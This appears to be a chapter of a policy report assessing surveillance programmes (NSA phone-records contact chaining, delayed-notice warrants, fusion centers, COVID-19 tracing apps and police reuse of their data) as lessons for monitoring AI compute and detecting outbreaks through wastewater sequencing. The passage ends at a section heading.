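A network sensor's location determines whose traffic it monitors. A sensor at the edge of a hospital's network monitors the traffic of the hospital's staff and of people who contact them. The same equipment on an internet provider's main cables would monitor the traffic of everyone in the region.

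### How contact chaining reaches so many people

Contact chaining uses metadata to find a suspect's associates. An analyst starts from one suspicious phone number, called the seed, and the first "hop" retrieves every number that has been in touch with it. The second hop adds every number in touch with those, and the third adds every number in touch with the second group. Breslow compares this to Six Degrees of Kevin Bacon, a game in which players link actors to Bacon through shared films (*What Does It Mean When the NSA Has Your Number?*, 2014).

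Suppose everyone has 40 contacts, with no overlap. One seed then leads to 40 people at the first hop, 1,600 at the second and 64,000 at the third. The National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the American programme, searched from about 300 seeds in 2012. On these assumptions, those seeds would lead to 480,000 people at the second hop and 19.2 million at the third.

The oversight board assumed that each phone number had 75 contacts, which gives 5,625 numbers at the second hop and more than 420,000 at the third. The starting numbers from one year would then bring in records involving over 120 million phone numbers. The emptywheel blog post *PCLOB Estimates 120 Million Phone Numbers in Corporate Store* (2014) explains why that estimate could be too high or too low. The count of Americans would be lower because friends share many of their contacts, some people use several phones, and many of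 the numbers are foreign. But a busy number, such as a voicemail service, connects huge numbers of strangers, and one such number left in the chain could bring in almost everybody.

The last hop therefore adds more people than all the earlier hops combined. If each person has 40 contacts, lowering the limit from three hops to two cuts the number of people reached by about 97%.

### Twelve success stories

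The programme ran on presidential orders for its first four years. From 2006 the government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, a security law Congress passed in October 2001. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed permission for the programme about every 90 days. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to *The Guardian*.

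*Statement of David Medine* (2014), the oversight board chairman's testimony to Congress, describes the rules. Phone companies sent the NSA their call records every day, but not the content of the calls. Before an analyst could search from a number, one of 22 officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then look up the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

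The NSA gained some advantages by holding the phone records itself. It could search its database in moments, while a request to a phone company might take days. It also kept records for five years, but companies had to keep them for only 18 months. Automatic access to records beyond a suspect's direct contacts could also expose links that investigators would never have looked for, such as an unremarkable friend of the suspect who was in regular contact with a second suspect.

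After the leak, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which surveillance had contributed. Only 12 involved the phone records. The rest relied on section 702, a separate power to collect foreigners' communications. The officials had chosen the 12 themselves, so the board was presumably looking at the programme's best results.

It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In five of the 12 cases, the records only helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link. In six others, they repeated or confirmed what the FBI learned by other means.

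The best known of these was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was already monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and it discovered the plan when Zazi e-mailed the courier with urgent questions about mixing explosives. The FBI had Zazi's home under constant watch within a day or so. The phone records later supplied a number for another plotter, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about him. So the NSA stopped a serious attack by monitoring one known target, with little help from its records on everybody else.

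That left one case in which the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego phone number was indirectly connected to a number in Somalia linked to the militant group al-Shabaab. The San Diego number belonged to Basaaly Moalin, whom the FBI had stopped investigating several years earlier for lack of information. A jury convicted Moalin and three others in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab. They had not planned an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but said the classified record did not support any suggestion in officials' public statements that the phone records were important to the case.

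Supporters also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where they came from. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who had been calling it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but it did not tell the FBI or put his name on a watchlist.

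### The case for keeping it

Three of the board's five members recommended ending the programme. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed, though they joined the majority in ten of its twelve recommendations. Brand argued that a preventive programme can't be judged only by whether it has already stopped an attack, because quick access to years of records from several companies might be critical to stopping the next large plot. Cook thought the majority had undervalued the records' usefulness in confirming and ranking leads.

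Brand in effect treats the programme as insurance, which can be worth having even if it is never needed. This is a reasonable way to think about rare disasters, but we can test it against several near misses from those years. The board noted that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Three plots are too few to prove that it would never have helped, but they make a large benefit look unlikely.

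A better argument for the programme is that finding no American link to a foreign plot, as happened in the five cases, lets investigators spend their limited time on something else. How useful that finding is depends on how complete the records are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign plot has an American participant. If the records would reveal 90% of such links, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would reveal only 30%, it falls to about 7%, and investigators should keep looking. American newspapers reported in February 2014 that the NSA was receiving less than a third of the country's call records, largely because it had fallen behind on mobile phones, whereas the board described the programme as collecting virtually all of them.

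Investigators might not need a national database even to establish reliably that nobody has called a particular foreign number. If they already know the number, they can ask each phone company whether anyone has called it. That would be slower, but the board did not find in any of the 12 cases that the NSA's extra speed had led to a result investigators could not otherwise have achieved.

These findings are about one programme and don't prove that bulk records are useless everywhere. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to its own bulk communications data in 2015, which suggests that its officers found the data useful for everyday work. Britain also kept the data for 12 months, compared with five years in the American programme. But frequent use isn't evidence that the work needed bulk collection, and the American programme did badly on that question.

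### A smaller programme with the same problem

Congress replaced the bulk programme in 2015. Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two hops of an approved target. The new system addressed several of the main objections to the old one, so it is a fair test of whether a more careful design produces better results.

According to the board's 2020 report, the new programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information that the FBI didn't already have. One led the FBI to check on a person, but it took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

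The new programme also collected far more than a two-hop limit might suggest. In 2018 the government obtained more than 434 million call records by targeting 11 people, the trade publication FCW reported from official figures. That is about 39 million records per target. If each target had used one phone and had 40 contacts, the companies would have handed over records for 41 phones per target, averaging almost a million records per phone. Some of the records were duplicates, a target may have used many phones, and the chains probably included some very busy numbers.

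The size of the collection made errors much worse. Phone companies repeatedly sent the NSA records it had no legal right to receive. Greg Nojeim, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FCW that one bad record at the first hop can bring in a huge number of bad ones at the second. In 2018 the NSA could not separate the lawful records from the others and began deleting everything it had collected under the new law since 2015. After more errors, it shut the programme down in early 2019.

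This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Medine had said the same of the earlier programme, where the board found no significant intentional misuse and blamed the violations on the programme's size and technical complexity. Honest staff and strict rules may therefore not be enough to keep a system like this within the law.

### What the new powers were used for instead

Officers who search a home or office under a warrant normally have to tell the occupant. Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets them search secretly and give notice later if a judge accepts that immediate notice could do harm, for example by causing a suspect to flee. Police and prosecutors were adamant that they needed this power against terrorism, according to *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases*, a post on the advocacy blog Privacy SOS.

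Congress later required the courts to publish annual figures, which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report*. In the 2013 fiscal year, investigators made 11,129 requests for delayed-notice warrants and extensions. Only 51 of these, or 0.5%, concerned terrorism, according to Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*, which uses the official figures. About 9,400, or 84%, concerned drugs. Judges rejected 11 requests. Notice was delayed by more than 60 days on average, and by 546 days in the longest case.

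The law allowed all of this. Section 213 applies to any federal crime, and some courts had already accepted delayed notice in drug cases before 2001. The figures would have surprised someone who had heard only the public arguments for the law and had not read it. This still counts as mission creep, because officials justified the law mainly as a counterterrorism measure, although it was broader than that from the day it passed.

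Fusion centers are offices where state, local and federal agencies pool information. After 2001, states used federal money to set up dozens of them so that a local police officer's clue would reach someone who understood its importance. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a two-year investigation of the information the centers had sent to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials at the centers drafted 610 intelligence reports over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department cancelled 188 of them, some because they had no useful information and others because they might have violated civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, 94 had some connection to terrorism. Many of the others were about drug or people smuggling.

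The subcommittee could not find a terrorist plot that these reports had helped to disrupt. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The department called the findings out of date and complained that the subcommittee had ignored the benefits that local police got from federal information. The second objection is fair, because the reports don't measure everything the centers do, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the reports themselves.

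Here too, lawmakers had foreseen most of the other uses. A 2007 statute describes fusion centers as a way to respond to "criminal or terrorist activity", and many centers openly adopted a mission covering all crimes. The statute did not authorize them to monitor lawful speech and religion. Yet one draft report covered a Muslim community group's reading list, and another covered a talk on positive parenting at a Muslim center. The department's reviewers stopped both before publication, but only after the information had been collected and written up.

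British newspapers made a similar complaint about local councils, which they accused of using "anti-terror laws" against people who let their dogs foul the pavement. The law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, dates from 2000, before the attacks. It allowed councils to carry out covert surveillance to prevent or detect crime or disorder, and ministers gave them access to communications data in late 2003. Using these powers against rubbish dumpers or rogue traders was petty in some cases, but Parliament had provided for it. In 2008 councils made only about 1,500 of the roughly 504,000 official requests for communications data.

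By contrast, officers from Poole Borough Council secretly followed a couple and their children for about three weeks that year to check whether the family really lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval and limited most covert surveillance to offences that carry at least six months in prison.

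The phone-records programme had almost the opposite problem. The NSA kept its searches largely to terrorism, but the government stretched the law to collect the records. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The majority of the board concluded that this did not authorise bulk collection, because the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA received them, and "relevant" would mean nothing if it covered every call in the country. The majority also found that the law gave the power to the FBI, not the NSA, and did not let the government order companies to hand over new records every day.

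Even the limit to terrorism weakened after the first search. From 2012, the NSA's system automatically copied all call records within three hops of an approved number into a separate database, the "corporate store". Court orders quoted by emptywheel confirm that analysts could search this database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting anyone of terrorism, and combine it with other data. Ordinary people whose records were included because of a chain of three phone calls lost most of the protection that the suspicion rule was supposed to give them.

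In these four cases, most of the later use could be seen in the legal text or the court's orders. The exceptions, such as the Poole family and the reading list, were more shocking but much less common. A planner can therefore predict much of the mission creep by reading the law and the orders that interpret it, if they are public, but the orders about phone records were secret for seven years.

### Watching networks for attacks by AI

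AI-driven attacks still have to send traffic to their victims, so sensors on the victims' networks remain useful. Signatures of known malware will probably help less than they did, because an attacker can have an AI system rewrite malware for each target. Defenders will need to rely more on detecting unusual behaviour and on faster repairs.

An employer could use these sensors to see when its staff log in, which machines they use and which outside services they contact. The sensors would usually not show whether AI had produced an attack. Hundreds of fast, varied attempts might suggest it, but ordinary scripts can also try many things quickly. A hospital has to block the intrusion either way, but a government that wants to find the people misusing AI would need records from the AI company or from the attacker's own computer.

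The experience with phone records is a poor guide to this kind of monitoring, and most of the differences favour the sensors. Large organisations face constant intrusion attempts and can hire testers to stage more, so they can find out within weeks whether their sensors work. Terrorist plots are so rare that after seven years the board had only one arguable discovery to assess. Speed is also likely to matter more with intrusions. Immediate access to call records made no difference in the cases the board examined, but an automated attack might finish before a company could answer a request for its logs.

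The comparison becomes more relevant if governments collect everyone's traffic to protect everyone. They would then hold the same kind of metadata as the NSA did and could also use it to trace who knows whom. To avoid this, organisations can share attackers' signatures and addresses with each other and keep their users' traffic to themselves.

### Watching the cloud and the chips

Cloud companies rent computers to customers. A cloud company generally knows who pays the bill, which machines the customer uses and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. It could therefore notice a large training run without reading the customer's data, because in such a run thousands of chips exchange data at high speed for weeks.

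It could not tell from this what the customer wanted the model for. It would also be very unlikely to notice someone misusing a finished model, because asking for help with a pathogen takes about as much computing as asking for help with homework. Somebody would have to read the conversations to tell the two apart, and this kind of content scanning intrudes much more on privacy.

A government could also build the monitoring into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to do this. Chips could produce verifiable reports of how much computing a training run used and, in more ambitious versions, of the data and training methods. Encrypted connections between chips could show which ones are working together and limit the size of a cluster. A chip could also prove its location, to show that nobody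 has smuggled it to a country under export controls, and refuse to run without a current licence.

A report of total computing or of a chip's location reveals little about any individual, especially if the chip is one of 100,000 in a data centre. Reports on training data, or on how people use a model after its release, could reveal much more. The paper warns that if these mechanisms are not designed carefully, governments could use them to increase surveillance, infringe citizens' privacy and suppress legitimate activities. It calls for rules on who may see the information and how they may use it, and it lists privacy protection among the problems that still need research.

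Chip monitoring is most attractive when it is narrow. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres, and O'Gara and colleagues want to focus on the handful of developers who train the most advanced models. Unlike the people in the NSA's database, these developers are wealthy companies with lawyers, and they know that someone is monitoring them. Verifiable reports might even increase freedom, since governments that could trust them might feel less need to ban chip sales to whole countries.

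But the narrow focus may not last. As training gets cheaper, a government that wanted to keep monitoring the same capabilities would have to extend its controls to universities, small companies and eventually people with gaming computers. The longer it did so, the more its programme would resemble the collection of everyone's phone records.

The same paper notes that chip companies could also use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example by stopping customers from connecting cheap gaming chips to train AI instead of buying the expensive ones. That would help the company's profits more than public safety. Licensing goes further, because whoever issues the licences can shut down a customer's computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it for less trusted users or for future situations in which the risks are high enough, and they describe their research as creating tools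 that governments can choose whether to use. Like Bostrom's standby surveillance system, these tools could be held in reserve until they are needed, but they could also be used for other purposes.

This kind of monitoring would do little to detect a person who works alone with a downloaded model on a home computer. Contact chaining requires a known suspect to start from and accomplices to find, and here there may be neither. The person also rents no cloud machines and sends no suspicious traffic unless the plan is a cyberattack. If the plan is to make a pathogen, the first useful trace is more likely to be an order for DNA or laboratory equipment.

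## What happened to the tracking systems built for COVID-19?

The American phone-records programme searched a whole country for a few plotters and produced very little in seven years. The systems that governments built for COVID-19 tracked a virus that thousands of people caught every day, so researchers could estimate how many infections a system prevented. Governments chose very different designs for the same job. In several countries, police or other officials soon wanted the data for other purposes, and which data they could get depended a good deal on the design.

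### What each system stored

Contact tracing means finding the people a patient may have infected, so they can stay at home before infecting others. Health workers traditionally do this by interviewing patients, which is slow, and patients can't name a stranger who sat next to them on a bus.

Singapore's TraceTogether app, launched in March 2020, used Bluetooth to detect other users' phones nearby. Balakrishnan (2020) told parliament in *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* that each phone kept its own encrypted log of these encounters. If the owner tested positive, officials downloaded the log "so that we knew their contacts" (Ong, 2023, *Opening remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*). The health ministry therefore built a central record of infected people's contacts, but not of everyone's.

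Israel could trace contacts without an app because its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, already ran a database known as "the Tool". According to *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021), the database had taken in metadata on all Israeli communications for nearly two decades, including the location of every mobile phone, even basic ones. The health ministry sent the agency a patient's details, and the agency, which didn't need anyone's consent, returned the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the identities of people who had been close by.

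Other systems recorded visits to places such as restaurants and stadiums. In Germany and the Australian states, people scanned a code at the door. Germany's privately developed Luca app logged each visitor's name, address, phone number and length of stay, according to IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022). The app encrypted the records so that only the venue and the local health office together could open them.

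China's health codes went further by controlling where people could go. Local apps combined telecommunications data with test results and showed a green, yellow or red code. People needed a green code to board a train and, in some cities, to enter a supermarket (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022, *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, Associated Press investigation).

Apple and Google took a different approach in 2020 and built "exposure notification" into their phones' operating systems. The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales used it, as did the German government's own app. It works like this:

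1. Each phone generates a random key every day. From that key it computes a new identifier every 10 to 20 minutes, and it broadcasts the current one by Bluetooth.
2. Phones nearby record the identifiers they receive, along with the time and signal strength, and delete them after about two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive can agree to upload the phone's recent daily keys. A server publishes them for all other phones to download.
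4. Every phone recomputes the identifiers from the published keys and looks for them in its own log. If it finds a match that was close enough for long enough, it warns its owner.

The server holds random keys from infected people, but no names and no list of who met whom. Even the phone that gives the warning can't identify whose key it matched, though someone who saw only one person that day can guess. But anyone who had already placed Bluetooth receivers around a town could use the published keys to link a day's sightings of the same infected person, though they still wouldn't have a name.

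### How many infections did they prevent?

The best evidence comes from the NHS app. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, from 24 September to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million notifications. About 6% of the people it notified later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9% for close contacts found by human tracers. The app reached 4.4 contacts for each infected user who agreed to notify others, while human tracers reached 1.8.

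The researchers estimated the cases averted in two ways. One was a model based on the number of notifications, the chance that a notified person was infected, how early the warning arrived and how well people obeyed it. It gave an estimate of 284,000, ranging from 108,000 to 450,000 depending on the assumptions. Obedience was the hardest factor to estimate. The share of people in quarantine who said they had followed the rules properly ranged from 11% in some surveys to more than 80% in others. The central estimate assumes that quarantine prevented 61% of onward transmission. Only about 100,000 of the 1.7 million notified people (6%) tested positive, so many of the averted cases must be among people they would have infected indirectly, further down the chain of infection.

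The other method ignored how the app worked and compared neighbouring local authorities that had had similar case rates before the launch. Those with more app users went on to have fewer cases, and the difference implied that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 317,000 to 914,000. For comparison, England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in that period.

People who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, which could bias estimates of its effect. Even before the app existed, case numbers differed between areas that would later have many users and areas that would have few, and the app can't have caused that difference. Matching areas by their earlier cases removed it, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences that arose later. They thought the true effect probably lay between the two estimates.

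A change to the app makes it more likely that its effect was real. On 29 October 2020 a new version became more sensitive and began sending 2.9 times as many notifications per infected user. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimated effect then rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. In the model, more notifications automatically raise the estimate, so the rise is evidence only if it also appears in the comparison between places. That comparison did show a larger effect after the change. Using the modelling method, the paper estimates that the app averted about a million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year.

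In 2020, the app sent three to six notifications for every case it averted, and most of those notified never reported a positive test. That seems worthwhile in a pandemic that was killing hundreds of people a day, but some people lost wages by staying at home. A similar app would help against an engineered virus only if the virus spread mainly between people who spent time close together.

The evidence on centralised tracing is less encouraging. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that by 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had identified 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 (3.5%) tested positive. The agency said the rate later rose to 4.6%. Among contacts whom patients named in interviews, it was about 24%. Interviews mostly produce family and friends, who are much more likely to be infected than strangers, so the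 gap partly reflects the different kinds of contacts each method was meant to find. The Shin Bet's tracking did reach strangers, and it located almost 30% of all confirmed patients, although interviewers would have found some of them anyway.

The Tool also made many mistakes. It was meant to find people who had been within two metres of a patient for at least 15 minutes, but it could flag someone on another floor of the same building. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that about 40% of the messages telling people to isolate proved unjustified when examined.

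Australia's national app, COVIDSafe, also let health officials see an infected user's contacts. Burke and colleagues report that it found only two cases that human tracers would otherwise have missed, though Australia had few infections to find for much of that time. These results don't prove that central records make tracing worse, and testing rules differed, so the Tool's 3.5% can't safely be ranked against the NHS app's 6%. But the Shin Bet could see every phone in the country, while the NHS app relied on volunteers, and there is no sign in the official figures that the extra intrusion produced better results.

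### Who else wanted the data?

Singapore's police asked for TraceTogether data in May 2020, while investigating a murder. The suspect hadn't installed the app, so they got nothing useful and found him by other means. On 8 June, after that request, Balakrishnan told a press conference that the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period", MustShareNews reported. By late December, more than 70% of residents were using the app or a token that did the same job.

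On 4 January 2021 the government corrected Balakrishnan. Tan (2021) said in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used* that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data. Balakrishnan told parliament that he had forgotten about the code when he made his promise, according to an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021). The speaker asked why nobody else in the government had noticed the mistake for months.

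After a public outcry, parliament passed a law on 2 February limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. The law allowed police use, which the minister had ruled out, but it was much stricter than the code that had applied all along. The police seem to have kept to the limits. Shanmugam later said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that they had made only the one request. This is the government's own account, but it is consistent with how little the data had helped the police.

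In Germany, a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz on 29 November 2021 and later died. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors persuaded the local health office to release records from Luca, a Covid tracing app. The office reportedly did so by simulating an infection at the restaurant (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). Police and prosecutors reached 21 guests this way. The prosecutors later apologised, and the state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings.

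Luca's encryption worked as intended, since the police couldn't open the records themselves. The privacy protection failed because the people with permission to open the records helped the police. Bostrom's "structured transparency" also requires several parties to agree, so it could fail in the same way.

After a biker gang leader was shot dead at a speedway in Perth, Australia, in December 2020, police obtained the check-in records of 2,439 people who had been there. The state's premier had promised that only contact tracers would see such data. Burke and colleagues say detectives solved the case by other means, including footprints, phone tracking and a confession. The state parliament banned police access in June 2021. Police in Victoria and Queensland also sought check-in data, and lawmakers there later tightened their rules.

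In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used COVID-19 health codes against bank customers who were travelling there to protest. The customers' savings at several rural banks had been frozen for months. One of them, Xu Zhihao, had tested negative before he left home, but his code turned red when he scanned it at Zhengzhou station. Police took him to a basement, where he met three other people who had come about their money. An official inquiry found that 1,317 people, many of whom had planned to protest, had received red codes.

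The authorities announced on 22 June that they had punished five people. At least one lost their job, according to Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. Three weeks after the announcement, depositors' codes began turning red again, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported. Somebody must have matched a list of bank customers to the health system, but Sixth Tone noted that the inquiry's announcement didn't explain how the officials got the customers' details.

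The police in Singapore, Mainz and Perth wanted information about past events, whereas the officials in Zhengzhou wanted to stop people from moving. The officials needed almost no information to do this, because the system already let them confine a person by changing the colour of that person's health code. Deleting location histories quickly would not have prevented this.

### Israel's courts and the Tool

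The Shin Bet began tracing contacts around 8 March 2020, a week before the government gave it legal authority to do so. On 26 April, the Supreme Court of Israel accepted in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) that the emergency had justified the government's decision, but required legislation for the tracking to continue. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law in July.

The law limited each authorisation to 21 days and allowed the government to use the Tool only if there was no suitable alternative. In practice, according to Verfassungsblog, the government renewed the authorisations more or less automatically and put too little effort into alternatives because it already had the Tool. On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this was neither reasonable nor proportionate. From mid-March the Shin Bet could trace contacts only in limited cases, mainly when a patient refused to cooperate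 with an interviewer.

The law expired that July. In late November, when the Omicron variant appeared, the government used emergency regulations to bring the tracking back for five days. The court allowed this because it was brief and narrow, but members of the Knesset from several parties opposed a new law, and the government let the regulations lapse.

The Shin Bet also used the Tool during clashes at Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque in May 2021. It texted people whose phones had been in the area to say that it had identified them as taking part in violence and would hold them accountable. Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds of people received the message. Some only lived or worked nearby, like Majd Ramlawi, who was serving coffee when it arrived. The Shin Bet admitted mistakes in the wording and scope of the messages but defended sending them. ACRI, a civil rights group, took the agency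 to court. Its *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024) reports that the judges dismissed the petition on 2 April 2024, after the state assured them that it had learned its lessons.

Burke and colleagues present the texts as a use of pandemic technology for other purposes. This is slightly misleading, because the Tool was a counterterrorism system long before it was a health system, and the agency could have sent the same texts without the pandemic. The government's earlier use of a security database to trace infections is a clearer case of mission creep. The pandemic's main effect on the Tool may have been to reveal it to the Israeli public, who hadn't known it existed.

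### What is left of them

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told the Associated Press in 2022 that a new power to monitor people is very unlikely ever to go away. Singapore is the best counterexample. It stopped collecting contact logs in April 2022 and stopped requiring check-ins that October. In February 2023 it deleted the identifiable data but kept names and phone numbers so that it could restart the system quickly if there was a dangerous new variant. It gave up that option a year later, when officials deleted the registration details and dismantled the servers, according to The New Paper's *TraceTogether, SafeEntry discontinued*. Only the data from the 2020 murder case remains, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

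Australia cancelled COVIDSafe in August 2022 as a waste of money. Most German states let their Luca contracts lapse that year, and the company behind Luca turned it into an app for paying restaurant bills. The NHS COVID-19 app closed in April 2023.

China is harder to judge. The government shut down the national travel code in December 2022, and in March 2023 the city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed a billion items of personal data from its COVID systems. But provinces and cities ran their own codes, so we can't infer much about the others from one city's deletion. Burke and colleagues had found procurement documents from early 2022 in which police in Heilongjiang province sought the ability to search, in real time, the test results of anyone in China. Abolishing the codes wouldn't necessarily end that kind of police access to health databases.

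In some places the pandemic mainly gave officials a new use for tools they were already buying. Police in Hyderabad, India, photographed people without masks, using tablets that could also check faces against a database of criminals. One man they photographed, the activist S. Q. Masood, sued to find out why. The police denied having used facial recognition on him, though they showed reporters that their app could do it. The cameras and the database had other purposes from the start, so the police had no reason to give them up when the pandemic and its mask rules ended.

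The Tool has survived too, although the Shin Bet no longer uses it to trace infections. ACRI's *Expanding the Authority of the Shin Bet* describes a ruling of 18 July 2024 that narrowed the clause the government had first relied on for contact tracing. The government may now use that clause to give the agency extra tasks only in extreme cases that are urgent or require secrecy, and the tasks must be reviewed periodically. The government can still give the agency extra tasks openly. *Government expands Shin Bet role in fight against Arab organized crime* (Kadri-Ovadia, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ministers approved 364.5 million shekels (about $120 million) and 130 new posts for the agency to fight weapons trafficking in Arab communities. Prime Minister Netanyahu said the state would draw on the agency's technological capabilities but did not say which, so it isn't clear whether they include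 the phone database.

The tracking systems that disappeared had mostly been built for the virus and had no other regular users, while those that survived had belonged to a police force or security service before the pandemic. Vaccination also brought a point at which governments clearly no longer needed tracing. A system for catching people who misuse AI would probably never reach such a point.

### Missing data and changeable rules

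Germany comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it had two systems at once, under the same police force and privacy laws, that differed only in what they recorded. The police in Mainz could get a guest list from Luca, but they could not have got one from the government's own app because exposure notification doesn't track locations, as 9to5Mac pointed out at the time.

England had a similar pair of systems, human contact tracers and an app. The tracers kept the names of people they had told to isolate, and in October 2020 the health department agreed to let police check, case by case, whether a particular person was among them. The department couldn't do this for people notified by the app, because it didn't know who they were.

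Where the data did exist, its protection depended on rules, which had a mixed record. The promises in Singapore and Western Australia failed because the police had legal powers that a minister's statement couldn't override. In Mainz, officials got around a restriction already in force. Singapore's statute and the Israeli court orders did better. But lawmakers can repeal or amend a statute, and the change may apply to data that people have already handed over. A change in an app's design generally affects only what it records from then on. If Singapore's parliament had widened the list of crimes in 2022, police could have searched whatever records the ministry still held, but no later law could have produced a list of the people an NHS app user had met in 2020.

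Because of this protection, health officials couldn't use exposure notification to see where people were catching the virus. Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, says that the privacy design also left the researchers with very little data. That is partly why their estimates of the app's benefit cover such a wide range. A government that wants to know whether its system works has an honest reason to collect more data.

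The limits on what the apps recorded also depended on Apple and Google, which could have loosened them as easily as they enforced them. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the NHS app that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited. This protected users' privacy, but two American companies had overruled an elected government on a matter of public health.

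These few systems weren't a random sample. The diversions are known because a minister answered a question in parliament, or because victims, lawyers or journalists drew attention to them. If a security service had secretly copied a contact database, the public might never have found out. An Australian inspector found that intelligence agencies had collected COVIDSafe data "incidentally", though there was no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. Exposure notification was also most popular in countries with fairly strong privacy laws, so those laws may partly explain its clean record. The German and English pairs reduce that problem, but two pairs can't establish how often a design that records less would prevent abuse by a government determined to commit it. Such a government could require a different app, as China's local authorities did.

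## Can outbreaks be detected without watching individuals?

Contact tracing starts with a person who has tested positive, but health officials can also do biosurveillance by testing sewage. A sample from a large city's treatment plant contains traces of hundreds of thousands of people, so officials can see that a virus is spreading among them without knowing who they are.

### From sample to alarm

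Brown University counts more than 3,000 sewage monitoring sites in 58 countries. At airports, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, tests wastewater from aircraft and asks arriving international passengers for nasal swabs. Giving a swab is voluntary and anonymous, and CDC (2026) announced in January that more than a million travellers had taken part.

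Officials can also test air drawn through a filter in a crowded hall, but results so far are mixed. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O’Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3% of air samples contained the COVID-19 virus and 17.2% contained influenza A. The influenza results closely followed national clinical data (correlation 0.86). The COVID-19 results did not correlate significantly with those from swabs or wastewater, and because nearly every sample was positive, a positive result gave little sign of whether infections were rising.

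Most monitoring uses PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to detect. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only what the laboratory has decided to look for. Metagenomic sequencing can also detect organisms the laboratory did not choose in advance. The laboratory sequences the sample in short fragments, called reads, and software compares them with databases of known organisms. This is enough to identify measles or a familiar strain of influenza.

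To find an engineered pathogen, the software can look for joins that are unlikely to occur in nature, such as a read that begins in a known virus and ends in a sequence common in laboratory work. An attacker who copied a natural virus exactly would leave no such join. The software can also flag fragments whose numbers grow exponentially from week to week. This would catch the copied virus too, but it needs several measurements, and the virus keeps spreading while they are taken.

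A single read is too short to reveal much. *NAO Updates, January 2025* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a flagged read and adds overlapping ones to reconstruct more of the genome. AI may then help interpret the sequence. In an example from IFP, a model predicts the shape of the protein that an unfamiliar sequence encodes and detects a resemblance to hemagglutinin, which influenza viruses use to infect cells. The software then passes the sequence to a human expert.

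### How early, and at what cost?

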